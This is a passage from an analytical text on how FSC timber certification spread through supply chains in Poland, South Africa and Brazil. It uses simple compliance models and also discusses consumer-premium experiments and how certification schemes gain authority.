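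Repeat orders give buyers more influence because suppliers risk losing future sales as well as current ones, and have more time to recover the cost of an audit. Brazilian campaigners who wanted to build domestic demand for certified wood first approached the furniture retailer Tok & Stok, which had long-standing suppliers and a well-developed quality control system to which it could easily add another requirement.

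### When a supplier complies

A simple inequality brings most of this together. A supplier that cares only about this year's profit will comply with a buyer's requirement if

q × R × (p + min(m, d)) > C

Here R is the supplier's yearly revenue and q is the share of it that comes from buyers who demand a certificate. C is the yearly cost of compliance, including the audit and any changes in practice. The other three terms are percentages of the selling price: p is any premium for certified goods, m is the profit margin, and d is the discount the supplier would have to offer to sell the same goods elsewhere.

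The inequality uses the smaller of m and d because a supplier that refuses can either give up the sale and its margin or sell elsewhere at the discount, and it will choose whichever costs less.

Suppose a sawmill has revenue of £1 million, earns a margin of 10 percent and sells 30 percent of its wood to chains that demand certificates but pay no premium. Compliance would cost £15,000 a year.

| Situation | Calculation | Amount at stake | Decision |
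|---|---|---|---|
| No other buyer exists | 0.3 × £1m × 10% | £30,000 | Comply |
| Others buy at a 2% discount | 0.3 × £1m × 2% | £6,000 | Refuse |
| Same discount, but the chains pay a 4% premium | 0.3 × £1m × (4% + 2%) | £18,000 | Comply |
| Same discount and no premium, but 80% of sales go to chains that demand certificates | 0.8 × £1m × 2% | £16,000 | Comply |

With 30 percent of sales at stake and no premium, the mill complies only if the discount is above 5 percent.

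The last row shows why it matters that buyers act together. A chain that buys 30 percent of the mill's wood cannot by itself make the mill comply when the discount is 2 percent. If its competitors adopt the same rule and q rises to 80 percent, the mill complies even though nobody pays more. The discount would probably rise too, since the remaining buyers would have more uncertified wood to choose from.

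The inequality leaves out some important things, starting with fixed costs, which make certification more expensive in the first year than later. In Poland, according to IIED, a chain-of-custody certificate cost about $3,000 to $8,000 at first and about $750 a year after that. Suppose a Polish factory with sales of $1 million sold 10 percent of its goods to British chains and could have sold them elsewhere at a 2 percent discount. Certification would save it $2,000 a year, or $10,000 over five years. The certificate would cost $6,000 to $11,000 over those five years, so it would probably pay for itself, but not in the first year.

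A factory's other fixed costs make it riskier to refuse a buyer's terms. If the sawmill loses 30 percent of its sales and cannot replace them, it must still pay for its buildings and machines, so it loses more than its ordinary profit on those sales. This is presumably why the French suppliers thought that losing a customer worth 22 percent of turnover would threaten their survival, even though the profit on those sales would have been a much smaller share of turnover.

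A supplier's decision also depends on what it expects buyers to demand in a few years. After Blank's announcement, Steven Sage, a marketing director at the certifier SmartWood, told A'Dair that Home Depot wanted "nothing but certified wood products in their stores by 2003". Blank had promised only to give preference to certified wood. A mill owner who believed Sage would have had a much stronger reason to get certified than one who had read the pledge closely. If the sawmill with no other buyer thinks there is only an even chance that the chains will enforce their rule, its expected loss from refusing falls from £30,000 to £15,000, which is no more than the cost of complying. Missed deadlines like those of the British buyer group could therefore give suppliers less reason to comply with the next demand.

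Finally, the inequality leaves out competition among suppliers. A retailer cannot carry out a threat to drop its suppliers until someone else can provide certified goods of the right quality and quantity. Homebase asked for certified wood before 1998, but it moved the Finnish contract only once certified wood was available in Sweden. The first competitor to get certified makes the threat credible to all the others, and a supplier that waits may lose the buyer's business. This fear may explain why Polish manufacturers got certified even though British buyers, the only ones asking for certificates, sometimes took less than 10 percent of their exports.

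## How a retailer's requirement travels back to the forest

B&Q dealt with importers, who dealt with factories, which dealt with sawmills, and it had no contract with the foresters who grew its wood. To find out how the retailers' pledges reached the forest, Bass and colleagues interviewed companies at each stage of the supply chains from Poland, South Africa and Brazil to Britain. They picked these countries because large areas of industrial forest there already had FSC certificates, so their cases probably make the process look more dependable than it was.

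### Poland

B&Q began by asking its direct suppliers for certified products. One of these suppliers was Premium Timber, a Bristol firm that bought wood products for the big DIY chains and had B&Q as its main customer. Premium went to Seeger Dach, a Polish maker of pine products it had dealt with for several years, and worked hard to convince the managing director, Wojciech Karlikowski, that certification was in both firms' interests.

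Karlikowski came from a forestry family and knew that Polish forests could easily meet FSC's standard. He took the idea to the director of the local state forest, who liked the prospect of showing foreigners how good Polish forestry was but would not pay for certification. Karlikowski agreed to pay, and the forestry department set up a fund to receive the contributions. In 1995 the forest run by the regional directorate at Szczecinek, in north-western Poland, became the first state-owned forest in the world to get an FSC certificate. It covered 662,563 hectares, about two and a half times the area of Luxembourg.

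The others in the supply chain could have their own reasons for meeting B&Q's requirement. Premium wanted to keep its main customer, Karlikowski wanted to secure his exports, and the forest director wanted recognition abroad.

The low cost of auditing such a large forest also helped. Bass and colleagues put the direct cost at 2 to 3 cents per cubic metre in the state forest at Kraków. Polish manufacturers paid into the certification funds in proportion to the timber they bought. If the forest's other customers also contributed, a factory buying 50,000 cubic metres would owe $1,000 to $1,500 at that rate, less than its initial spending on its own chain-of-custody certificate.

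Other processors made similar deals with their own directorates, and by 2001 almost half of Poland's state forests were certified. Each newly certified forest made it easier for the next factory to get certified. Complex, a former ship-maintenance firm in Gdańsk, had started making garden fences, and in 1997 its British customer Grange Fencing asked it to get certified. This took only a year because most of its timber already came from certified forests. Complex later found Danish customers who insisted on FSC certification, though its Spanish customers were not interested.

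### South Africa

The South African forest owners took more persuading. B&Q's agent there, Alpine Trading, told exporters of cheap pine furniture and shelving that from 2000 B&Q would buy only from FSC-certified suppliers. Frost, Mayers and Roberts (2003) report in *Growing credibility?* that some firms regarded certification as a "money-making racket" and that at first generally only those selling directly to B&Q would consider it. Even these firms could not comply without their suppliers' help, because no South African forest was certified. Alpine and several manufacturers therefore organised a meeting where SGS, a certification company, explained FSC to the sawmills and timber companies.

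The two largest private forest owners, Sappi and Mondi, could have ignored the demand for certificates. Both concentrated on paper, whose buyers did not ask for them. Even in their sawn-timber divisions, wood for furniture and similar products was a very small part of the business, according to IIED's country study of South Africa. Because so little revenue was at stake, the inequality in the previous section would predict that both companies refused.

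Divisions of a large company sometimes decide separately. Sappi's sawmills dealt directly with the furniture makers and felt pressure to certify, while its plantation division did not. The plantation division agreed to certification after the mills agreed to pay half the cost of certifying the forests, which Sappi estimated at R500,000 ($79,000). A manager at Alpine thought the breakthrough at Mondi came when Mondi's biggest sawn-timber customer decided to get certified. Mondi also wanted systems that would cope with forthcoming South African laws, and the cost was small for a company of its size.

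By early 2001 nearly 800,000 hectares of South African forest had FSC certificates, and by July IIED counted 830,808:

| Owner | FSC-certified area, July 2001 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mondi | 431,301 ha | Requests from timber customers, preparation for new laws |
| SAFCOL, the state forestry company | 271,362 ha | Criticism at home, possibly the coming privatisation |
| Sappi | 48,507 ha | Pressure from furniture makers on its sawmills |
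| Others | 79,638 ha | Various, including charcoal sales to Germany |

B&Q was responsible for only part of this. SAFCOL began to receive requests from buyers only once certification was under way, although customers did put pressure on its sawmill at Weza. Sappi is the clearest case of customer demand, and also the smallest of the three. It managed about 550,000 hectares in southern Africa and got FSC certificates for less than a tenth of that area, the plantations that grew logs for its sawmills. The plantations that supplied its paper mills, where no customers were asking for FSC certification, had only ISO 14001 certification.

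### Fear of the Poles

The South African exporters came under much more pressure once certified Polish pine came on to the market. Poland was one of their main competitors in cheap DIY goods, and a British chain could now move closer to its FSC target by replacing a South African pine door with a Polish one. The exporters worried that they would lose access to Britain altogether.

Bass and colleagues judge that this fear was misplaced, because publicity about certified wood had overstated what British buyers were doing. B&Q later dropped its 2000 deadline and chose to work with suppliers still trying to get certified. Some of the first South African firms to get certificates were disappointed, because they had expected B&Q to reward them with orders taken from uncertified competitors.

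Still, the exporters probably did better by overestimating the threat than they would have by judging it correctly. Moxwood, a door maker with 600 employees, believed that getting certified early had kept its South American competitors out of the market for at least a year, and South African firms gained business from Homebase. B&Q did not need to enforce its rule strictly, because each exporter expected its competitors to comply.

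### The cost of keeping certified wood separate

For many of these firms, only a minority of customers wanted certificates. Those customers could still cause a factory to buy only certified wood, because the chain-of-custody rules require factories to keep certified and uncertified wood apart, which is a lot of work. One South African firm described it to Frost and colleagues as "painful and laborious". It also confused workers, who could not always see why they should treat two identical boards differently. A factory that buys only certified wood avoids nearly all of this work. One manufacturer with more than 1,000 employees needed only about a dozen people to run its system, including the security staff who controlled access to the site.

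Whether it pays to go that far depends on a simple comparison. A firm does better to buy only certified wood if

(1 − s) × V × c < K

Here V is the volume of wood the firm uses in a year, s is the share of that wood its customers want certified, c is the extra cost of certified wood per cubic metre, and K is the yearly cost of keeping certified and uncertified wood apart. The left-hand side is the extra amount the firm spends on certified wood for customers who did not ask for it.

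Suppose a door factory uses 10,000 cubic metres of boards a year, 30 percent of them for British chains that require certificates. Keeping certified and uncertified boards apart would cost the factory £10,000 a year. If certified boards cost £1 more per cubic metre, using them for all its other customers would cost £7,000, so the factory switches completely. It then orders 10,000 cubic metres of certified boards from its sawmill instead of 3,000.

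The sawmill may then make the same calculation. If it produces 40,000 cubic metres of boards and certified logs cost an extra 20p per cubic metre of boards, using them for its other customers too would add £6,000. Keeping certified and uncertified wood separate would cost £10,000, so the sawmill switches entirely. The forest then supplies certified logs for 40,000 cubic metres of boards, although the retailers wanted only 3,000, or 7.5 percent. But if certified boards had cost the door factory £2 more, it would have kept separate stacks and passed on a demand for only 3,000.

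Several of the South African firms behaved much like this. Moxwood sold almost two thirds of its goods in Britain, saw no efficient way to separate its stock, and pressed all its suppliers to get certified. At Sappi's Lomati sawmill, where 40 percent of the logs came from certified plantations, staff sprayed the ends of those logs with paint and stored them apart. Sappi's sawmills lobbied the company to certify the rest of its saw-timber plantations, and it did. SAFCOL's mill at Weza took all its logs from one certified plantation, so all its output was certified, although about 70 percent went to South African manufacturers and most of the rest to builders. The effect is strongest in the forest itself, because auditors assess the whole area under one manager and cannot certify only the trees destined for B&Q.

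A company with several sites can keep certified and uncertified wood separate more cheaply. Braecroft Timbers owned five sawmills and certified only the two next to its export factories, so the demand for certification never reached the other three. Some firms put up with stocking both kinds of wood because they needed sizes that only small independent sawmills cut, and few of those sawmills had certificates.

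The cost of keeping certified timber separate can also deter a firm from seeking certification. Surejoy, which had 95 employees and sold almost everything in Britain, applied for a certificate only once it knew that all the timber it bought could be certified. Until then, it had not passed its British customers' demand on to its suppliers. Small firms in South Africa still face a similar problem. According to SA Forestry Online's *The Chain of Custody communication gap in South Africa*, the yearly audits may not be worth the cost for small furniture makers unless local demand grows or they export enough.

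Paper mills found the requirement hardest to meet, because they mix chips from many forests in the same pulp. FSC at first required 70 percent certified material before a paper or fibreboard product could carry its label, and few mills could get that much. In 2000 it cut the minimum to 30 percent and planned to raise it to 50 percent in 2005. In South Africa the lower minimum seems to have increased the pressure on growers, even though a mill no longer had to convert most of its suppliers. NCT, a growers' cooperative that sold most of its timber as chips, offered members an extra R5 a tonne for certified wood, and Sappi made plans to certify its pulpwood plantations.

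### Builders, joiners and railway sleepers

Construction accounted for more than half of British wood consumption, but its buyers rarely asked suppliers for certificates. In early 2001 TTJ reported that demand for certificates came mainly from DIY retailers and public bodies and was much weaker in construction, joinery and furniture.

Clarks Wood, a merchant with a turnover of £10 million, sold hardwood mainly to joinery manufacturers. It had joined WWF's buyer group early, partly to move away from Brazilian mahogany, and it pressured its own suppliers. But no customer had given it an ultimatum of the kind B&Q's suppliers feared. By 2000 it had links with most certified producers in the tropics and could have switched entirely to certified wood if it had found the buyers. It sold 80 percent of its certified wood to customers who had not asked for certification. Joiners wanted particular sizes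 and were often unwilling to try other species. The certified plywood it imported from Brazil was hard to sell because it came in an unfamiliar grade and cost more than other plywood of similar quality.

A factory could, at almost no extra cost, supply certified pine boards even to customers who did not care about certification. Clarks Wood could not do that with tropical hardwood, so demand from the few customers who cared did not lead it to supply certified wood to the rest.

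Railtrack cared about certification, but at first the contractors who bought its sleepers did not. In 1998 Railtrack set a target that, by the end of 2000, it would use only wood from forests that were certified or working towards certification. It wrote this into its sleeper specifications and contract requirements, so contractors could no longer treat certification as just a head-office aspiration.

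Railtrack also had to find wood that met the requirement in its contracts. British sleepers had traditionally come from only two species, so Railtrack tested others and found 14 that were suitable. It also arranged training for manufacturers and tried to persuade its existing suppliers in France and Western Australia to get certified. By August 2000, 45 percent of its hardwood sleepers came from a certified operation in South Africa and 10 percent from one in Guatemala. Because Railtrack changed its contracts and looked for certified wood at about the same time, we cannot tell how much the contract requirement would have achieved alone.

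The rest of the timber trade changed later. TTJ reported on interviews with timber companies and their customers in seven European countries. The interviews suggested that traders' own purchasing policies had become at least as important as public procurement in driving demand. By then certified products were readily available, so buyers no longer faced one of the difficulties that Clarks Wood and Railtrack had.

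### The Brazilian Amazon

Many of the 1991 protesters had been thinking of the Amazon. In the early 1990s B&Q dropped all its Brazilian wood suppliers, including those selling softwood from other parts of the country, because of concern about illegal logging in the Amazon. Very few producers in the Amazon got certified as a result. By 2001 only two of Brazil's nine certified operations were in natural tropical forest.

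Precious Wood Amazon, the first company in the Amazon to be certified, wanted to prove to its investors that it managed its forest well. It began to think about the market only when buyers came looking for certified timber. Its example encouraged Gethal, a nearby plywood company, which tested the market with some of Precious Wood's timber before certifying its own forest. Gethal expected to gain customers, but it was also under pressure from an investor that had made certification a condition of buying a majority stake.

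European retailers had little influence because Amazon loggers barely depended on them. Only 14 percent of the region's timber left Brazil, and southern Brazil alone consumed more than twice as much tropical timber as the European Union imported. B&Q had also stopped buying, so it had no orders left to withhold. It could still reward certified producers with new business, as it showed when it began to consider certified hardwood from Bolivia, but the chance of gaining a customer is a weaker incentive than the risk of losing one.

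Certification also required far more of the Amazon companies than of the Polish foresters, who had needed to change very little. Gethal, which had bought most of its wood from local suppliers, had to buy forest land, plan its harvests and change how it felled trees. Much of this only brought it into line with Brazilian law, which many loggers ignored. Precious Wood's logging methods reportedly cost 30 percent more than the usual ones. The company harvested 49 species to make the forest profitable, and exported the less familiar ones for less than its average cost of production.

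Buyers had more success in the south of Brazil, where companies grew pine and eucalyptus in plantations. Duratex, a large manufacturer of fibreboard, got certified in 1998 to meet Home Depot's requirements. Chindwell Doors, which supplied B&Q with cabinet doors, told a manufacturer there that it would lose Chindwell's business unless it got certified, and the manufacturer started the process.

### What the successful chains had in common

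Premium Timber and Clarks Wood were both British middlemen who wanted their suppliers to get certified. Premium could tell a factory that Premium's main customer, B&Q, insisted on certification, while Clarks Wood could not name any such customer. That seems to be the most important difference between the supply chains that worked and those that didn't. At each stage, the supplier has to believe that an order it needs depends on the certificate.

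The chains that worked also dealt in pine, which a certified forest could supply in the usual sizes at about the usual price. The forests were already close to FSC's standard, and one directorate or company could certify hundreds of thousands of hectares with a single decision. Polish and South African pine had all these advantages, so we can't tell from these cases which were essential. Railtrack managed without the first advantage, but only with more effort and at a higher price.

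The last advantage can turn into a weakness, as Polish manufacturers discovered. Until recently about two thirds of Poland's forest was FSC-certified, according to an FSC statement reposted by the Book Chain Project (2023). Then six regional directorates of the state forests, covering about 2 million hectares, gave up their certificates. SPPD's *Biuletyn nr 2* (2022), a newsletter of the Polish panel makers' association, contains a warning that leaving FSC would cut manufacturers off from certified wood and lose them customers and contracts built up over many years. FSC's *Status of forest management certification in Poland* (2023, updated March 2024) reports an open letter in which the industry's main associations said that tens of thousands of jobs had already gone. FSC, which has an interest in that conclusion, called the shortage of certified wood one of the causes.

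A Polish manufacturer brought the state forests into FSC in 1995 by offering to pay, but in 2022 the whole industry could not keep them there, even though its foreign customers still wanted the certificate. The Gdańsk directorate's certificate had lapsed by April 2023, and a letter to its forest districts shows that it did not declare it was rejoining until January 2025 (RDLP w Gdańsku 2025).

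## What shoppers will pay and why businesses ask for certificates anyway

Early supporters of certification assumed that shoppers would pay for it. In a 1991 WWF survey, two thirds of consumers said they would pay up to 13.6 percent more for tropical wood products from sustainable sources. According to Bass and colleagues, such surveys led people to assume a premium of 5 to 15 percent. The big British DIY chains then refused to pay suppliers any premium. They may have judged their customers correctly, because shoppers have generally paid less extra in shops than they said they would in surveys.

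### What people say and what they buy

Americans gave similar answers about other goods. In a 1999 survey, 76 percent said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment certified as not made in a sweatshop. In 2006, more than half of coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, whose label promises farmers a minimum price. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, suspect that such answers partly reflect what people think they ought to say. Promising an interviewer an extra dollar costs nothing, and refusing may be embarrassing.

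Anderson and Hansen (2004), in *Determining Consumer Preferences for Ecolabeled Forest Products*, measured actual purchases. In the autumn of 2002, they offered customers at two Home Depot stores in Oregon virtually identical plywood with and without an ecolabel. At equal prices, the labelled plywood made up about 67 percent of sales. When it cost 2 percent more, which would be 40 cents on a $20 sheet, its share fell to 37 percent. If the mix of customers stayed the same, roughly three in ten would choose the labelled plywood at an equal price but would not pay the premium.

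In FSC's *Ecolabel Study* (2003), a vice president of FSC's American branch welcomed the results as further evidence that certification could help companies increase their market share. The results support that claim only where certified plywood costs no more than uncertified plywood. Anderson and Hansen warned against applying figures from two stores to the general population. They also pointed out that people buy plywood mainly on price, and thought a label might do better on furniture.

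The coffee experiment was much larger. Hainmueller and colleagues ran it in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009, using the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99. In half the stores, the bins customers scooped the coffee from carried a Fair Trade label. In the other half, they carried a placebo label of the same size and colour with only the supplier's brand name. After four weeks the stores swapped labels. Any bright new label might attract attention and raise sales, so the placebo let the researchers isolate the effect of the words "Fair Trade". Sales of the two coffees were almost 10 percent higher with the real label.

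The researchers then raised both prices by a dollar in half the stores at a time, with a label telling customers that the extra money supported Fair Trade. Sales of the blend fell by 30 percent, and sales of the only other coffee still at $10.99 rose by almost 16 percent. Sales of the French roast hardly changed. In earlier promotions, a 1 percent change in the price of either coffee had moved its sales by about 4 percent in the opposite direction. Based on that, an 8 percent price rise might have cut French roast sales by about a third.

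This is the best evidence that some shoppers will pay for ethics. They were not a tiny group, since the French roast normally sold almost twice as much as the blend. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with a fall of about 13 percent. Buyers of the cheaper blend treated a price rise for a good cause like any other price rise.

Tests of fair-labour labels are harder to interpret. In 2005 Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards*, tried a "Fair and Square" label on candles and towels at ABC Carpet and Home, a fashionable furnishings store in Manhattan. Sales of the labelled brands rose by about 10 percent at unchanged prices, and by 16 to 33 percent when the store also raised their prices by 10 to 20 percent. Sales don't usually rise with price, but perhaps customers took the higher price as a sign of quality, or as proof that the claim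 was genuine. The customers were also unusual, because the store was expensive and known for supporting social causes.

*The Socially Conscious Consumer* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) later listed the New York test among several that could not separate a label's effect from other changes over the same weeks. Another on the list used identical athletic socks in a Michigan department store, some labelled as made under good working conditions. Only 43 percent of customers chose the labelled socks when the prices were equal, and about 25 percent did when the labelled socks cost more.

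For their own four-week experiment in 2010, they randomly assigned 111 Banana Republic outlet stores to display a sign about fair working conditions, a sign about fashion, or no sign. The sign about working conditions increased sales of a $130 linen suit by 14 percent but had no detectable effect on sales of $18 yoga trousers or $12 T-shirts. One positive result out of three, with a margin of error from 2 to 26 percent, may be partly due to chance. Prices were also the same in every store, so the experiment didn't measure how much extra shoppers would pay. However, only the company vouched for the claim on the sign, and an independent certificate might have worked better.

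Newer studies have not settled the matter. Harvard Business Review's *Products Labeled Sustainable Sell Better* (2025) uses more than ten months of Amazon data to compare hundreds of products with and without the "Climate Pledge Friendly" label. Better sales don't show that shoppers will pay a higher price, though. Brettel studied 58,000 purchase decisions in an online fashion store and found that a higher premium could strengthen a label's effect. But Green Queen's *Eco-Labels Aren't As Effective As We Think* covers a preprint that found smaller effects after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. The preprint also found that labels tend to work better online than in shops, where people think more about convenience.

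The largest premiums still come from hypothetical choices. FSC (2026) reported an experiment in Japan in which shoppers chose between descriptions of wooden desks from Indonesia, and researchers inferred how much they valued each feature. Some were willing to pay 4.9 to 21.3 percent more for desks whose FSC label also carried claims about benefits to the climate or wildlife. Nobody had to buy a desk, so this is a stated preference, like the answers in the 1991 survey. Even so, the premium came only from a niche group, mainly older women with higher incomes and people who worked in timber-related industries. Shoppers in general cared most about comfort, price and design, and only a third of Japanese consumers recognise the FSC label.

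### Why retailers ask

If certification had depended on shoppers paying premiums, it would probably have remained niche. In 2006 Lars Gulbrandsen published an article on eco-labelling subtitled "Are Consumers Insignificant?" His thesis, *Non-state global environmental governance* (2009), which includes the article, attributes the adoption of certification mainly to environmental groups, which formed coalitions with big retailers and put pressure on producers, especially large companies that depended on exports. *The Origins and Growth of Social and Environmental Certification Programs* (Auld 2007) follows Gulbrandsen in stressing pressure on large companies with well-known brands, and describes certification as a "business-to-business tool" for limiting the damage from bad publicity.

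Seafood campaigners tried to influence both shoppers and businesses. According to Gulbrandsen (2009), in *The emergence and effectiveness of the Marine Stewardship Council*, the Monterey Bay Aquarium in California gave shoppers wallet cards that listed fish from well-run fisheries. A study commissioned by the aquarium concluded that more than a million cards had not changed the seafood market or the decline of the fish stocks they were meant to protect. WWF instead wanted a partner that could get certified fish into supermarkets, so it joined Unilever, then the world's largest buyer of frozen fish, to set up the Marine Stewardship Council, a certification scheme modelled on FSC.

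However, the cards were not a fair test of what shoppers would pay, because more than a third of fish in the United States were sold under the wrong name and even a determined shopper could easily buy the wrong one. Working through businesses also had limited success. At the end of 2008, 12 years after WWF and Unilever announced their partnership, certified fisheries and those under assessment together accounted for only 7 percent of wild-caught seafood sales.

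Retailers want certificates more for protection against campaigns than for the premium they could charge. A campaign threatens sales of everything in the shop, including paint and taps, while a premium applies only to the certified goods. Suppose a DIY chain sells £1 billion of goods a year, including £100 million of wood, at a 10 percent profit. If a campaign drove away 2 percent of its customers, the chain would lose £2 million of profit a year. If it charged 2 percent more for certified wood and made 37 percent of its wood sales at that price, as in Oregon, it would take in only £740,000 extra.

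Certificates also had some practical uses. Certified products carried the manufacturer's certificate number, so a retailer could trace a defective shelf to the factory that made it. Before, the retailer might have known only the country. Some South African manufacturers found this uncomfortable, because a retailer could check the numbers in a competitor's shop and see whether its own supplier was also supplying the competitor.

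Some companies also have to worry about future supplies. A company that sells frozen fish needs fish stocks to survive, whatever its customers will pay for a label. Supply was probably less of a concern for the DIY chains, which could buy pine from several countries.

Above all, the requirement cost retailers little. Their staff spent time tracing wood and looking for certified sources, but suppliers paid for the audits. Requiring certificates could therefore be worthwhile as protection against a campaign, even if a retailer did not think one was very likely.

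### Willingness to pay and the power to embarrass

One could argue that business demand is only consumer demand passed on by companies. Customers wrote to B&Q, the public sent Home Depot hundreds of thousands of messages, and both companies changed their policies. A brand needs protection only because customers might abandon it. Gulbrandsen himself counts consumer concern, along with activism, among the main causes of the first seafood labels. Canned tuna gained market share after the "dolphin-safe" label appeared in 1990, according to research that Hainmueller and colleagues cite.

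Retailers were responding to the public, as the objection says, but the public can embarrass a company badly even when shoppers are barely willing to pay more for certified products. Somebody who never buys plywood can still chain himself to the shelves at Home Depot. A few hundred protesters may change the rule for all the wood a retailer buys. A shopper who pays a premium supports only the wood he buys himself, and he has to notice the label and pay extra each time.

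Retailers' behaviour suggests they were more worried about embarrassment than about meeting customer demand. If they had been responding to demand, they would have had good reason to advertise the certificates and charge for them. Bass and colleagues saw little sign that retailers were spending money to make customers aware of certification, and suggested that the main motive might be to manage risk and protect their reputations. They reasoned that if demand had come directly from consumers, more retailers would have asked for certified wood and a premium would have emerged. Most of Britain's certified timber was also still reaching its final users without a label in 2001, so shoppers could hardly have been paying for one.

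Anderson and Hansen's plywood experiment may explain why retailers took the threat seriously even though so few shoppers would pay more. At equal prices, two thirds of the plywood customers bought was labelled. Someone who will not pay 40 cents for a better-managed forest might still leave a chain accused of destroying forests for one across the road that charges the same. A preference too weak to support a premium could therefore still do a retailer serious harm. This is a guess, because customers in the experiment were choosing between sheets of plywood, not between shops.

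When retailers ask for certificates to avoid embarrassment, somebody has to keep watching them. Customers who paid a premium would give retailers a reason to stock certified wood whether or not campaigners were paying attention. B&Q has nevertheless required certificates for about three decades since the protests of 1991, perhaps partly because certified pine soon cost it no more than other pine.

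### Who paid and who gained

Audit costs varied more than a hundredfold. A study of six natural forests in Latin America put them at $0.26 to $1.10 per cubic metre, and at up to $4 for very small areas, compared with 2 to 3 cents in Kraków's state forest.

Most of these sums are still small when the wood reaches a shop. An ordinary sheet of plywood takes very roughly a tenth of a cubic metre of logs, so a forest audit costing $0.26 to $1.10 per cubic metre would add about 3 to 11 cents to the cost of the sheet. A 2 percent premium on a $20 sheet is 40 cents, which would easily cover the audit. It would cover little of the cost of managing a forest differently, which was much larger than the audit cost for a company like Precious Wood Amazon.

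Fair Trade requires buyers to pay certified coffee farmers a minimum price or the market price, whichever is higher, plus a premium of 20 cents a pound. Many American retailers still charge customers the same as for other coffee, which they can afford to do because the farmer's share of the retail price is so small. FSC sets no price for certified wood, which left buyers and sellers to bargain over payment.

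The DIY chains had strong bargaining power, and producers and processors usually paid for certification. Two of the three large South African forest companies covered the cost from their central budgets. They expected few direct financial benefits, but justified the expense by improvements to their management systems, their reputation and their relations with local people. Some middlemen helped their suppliers. Grange Fencing, for example, contributed to the initial cost of about £5,000 for certifying Complex, its Polish supplier.

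Premiums did appear where certified wood was scarce. Bass and colleagues collected these examples in 2000 and 2001:

| Certified product | Premium | Who paid it |
|---|---|---|
| Softwood goods for British DIY chains | Normally none | – |
| Scottish timber | £1 a ton | Some sawmills |
| Well-known hardwoods from Brazil and Papua New Guinea | Up to 20% | Mainly Dutch buyers |
| Gethal's plywood from the Amazon | 7–8% on average | Buyers in certain European markets |
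| Hardwood railway sleepers | Up to 30% | Railtrack |

Railtrack first said it would not pay extra, but found that it could not get certified sleepers otherwise. Part of the 30 percent premium came from buying from many small sources instead of ordering in bulk from one or two. Observers expected the Scottish premium to last only as long as the shortage, and many expected the same of the hardwood premiums.

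Even without a premium, a supplier could gain from extra sales. One supplier, Complex, was selling 60 percent more than three years earlier. Certification had brought it new customers, though Complex had also expanded its capacity. Other suppliers paid for certification only to avoid losing business to certified competitors. They were more likely to resent the expense, because they could see the retailers improving their reputations while refusing to pay more for the wood.

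Paledson and Cascol, two manufacturers in southern Brazil, were in the worst position. They bought certified timber from one large company, Klabin, at prices that were high for Brazil, and sold their goods to a few powerful retailers. They could not pass on the extra cost, and all they gained from paying it was access to the market. They told interviewers they were disappointed that European buyers would not pay a premium.

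The retailers' own demand weakened when certified wood cost more. Great Mills, a British DIY chain, paid a small premium for certified hardwood but none for softwood. Homebase did not stock Gethal's plywood, partly because the range of sizes was limited and partly because it thought the price was high. The customers in Oregon were similar, since most of them chose certified plywood until it cost 2 percent more. A producer whose forest needed expensive improvements could not count on retailers or shoppers to pay for the work.

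## How a certification scheme gains authority and why its rules shift

Forest owners who faced expensive improvements and could expect no premium could ignore FSC, and from the mid-1990s they could also get a certificate from other schemes on easier terms. FSC had to persuade forest owners, retailers and campaigners that its rules were the ones to follow, but rules that pleased one group often annoyed another.

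### Three grounds for accepting a scheme

Cashore's 2002 article uses the sociologist Mark Suchman's three grounds for accepting an organisation's authority. A company's acceptance of a scheme is pragmatic if the scheme serves its interests, moral if its managers believe the scheme is right, and cognitive if they take the scheme so much for granted that they never consider doing without it. Acceptance of barcodes is cognitive. A private body sets the rules for them, yet a food manufacturer prints one on every packet without debating whether to support the system.

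Pragmatic acceptance is the easiest to win because nobody has to change their mind about forestry. A sawmill owner who thinks certification is a racket will still get certified to keep a large customer, but he will drop the certificate as soon as it costs more than it saves. In an earlier example, a sawmill spent £15,000 on certification to avoid losing £16,000. If the discount for selling elsewhere fell from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, the loss would be only £14,400, and the mill would leave the scheme. An owner who believed in the rules would be unlikely to leave over such a small change.

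Even B&Q, which had helped to set up FSC, gave pragmatic reasons for supporting it. In DIY International's *B&Q declares support for FSC* (2002), Alan Knight called FSC the system "which best meets our current needs". He liked its single label, strict audits and backing from environmental groups. He also wanted certification schemes to pay more attention to retailers, saying "We buy wood and sell wood products, not forests".

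Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that a scheme has no meaningful authority if companies and campaigners reconsider their support with each decision. By that test, a scheme with only pragmatic support does not govern anyone, including its customers. Moral support lasts longer but is also conditional. A campaigner who backs a scheme because its rules protect old forests will turn against it if the rules stop doing so.

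### The three phases

In a 2007 article, Bernstein and Cashore describe how a certification scheme might turn pragmatic support into something more durable. They drew on more than 230 interviews, mostly about forestry, and divided the process into initiation, building wide support, and political legitimacy.

During initiation, most of the companies that join already come close to meeting the standard. Collins Pine, a forest company in Oregon, backed FSC early because it wanted to distinguish itself from competitors whose logging drew heavy criticism. Small private owners willing to put the environment before profit also joined. Because these members had little to change, the rules could be strict enough for campaigners to approve of and still cheap for members to meet, but they also made little difference in the forests.

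To change more, a scheme has to attract companies that are further from meeting its standard, which is the central difficulty of the second phase. Strict rules keep most of these companies out, but loosening them disappoints the campaigners who gave the scheme credibility and removes the distinction its first members joined for. Campaigners are also likely to ask for stricter rules at this point, because the first members have shown that companies can meet the existing ones.

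Suppose there are 100 forest companies of equal size. To meet a certification scheme's rules, the best company would have to spend 10 cents more per cubic metre, the next best 20 cents, and so on up to $10 for the worst. A certificate is worth $2 per cubic metre to each company because it protects sales, so 20 companies join. If the scheme then relaxes its rules enough to halve these costs, 40 companies will find it worth joining.

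But the certificate was worth $2 only because campaigners left alone the retailers that sold certified wood. If the campaigners denounce the new rules, retailers have less reason to ask for the certificate. If its value falls below $1, the scheme will have fewer than the 20 members it started with. The campaigners would do better to keep the strict rules and put more pressure on buyers, since a certificate worth $4 would also bring in 40 companies. For this reason, Bernstein and Cashore expect boycotts and public shaming to be typical of this phase.

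In the third phase, companies and campaigners accept the scheme as the place to settle their disputes, even when a decision goes against them. They still argue over the rules, but they no longer threaten to leave. The scheme can then raise its standards without putting its members at a disadvantage, because nearly every competitor is a member too.

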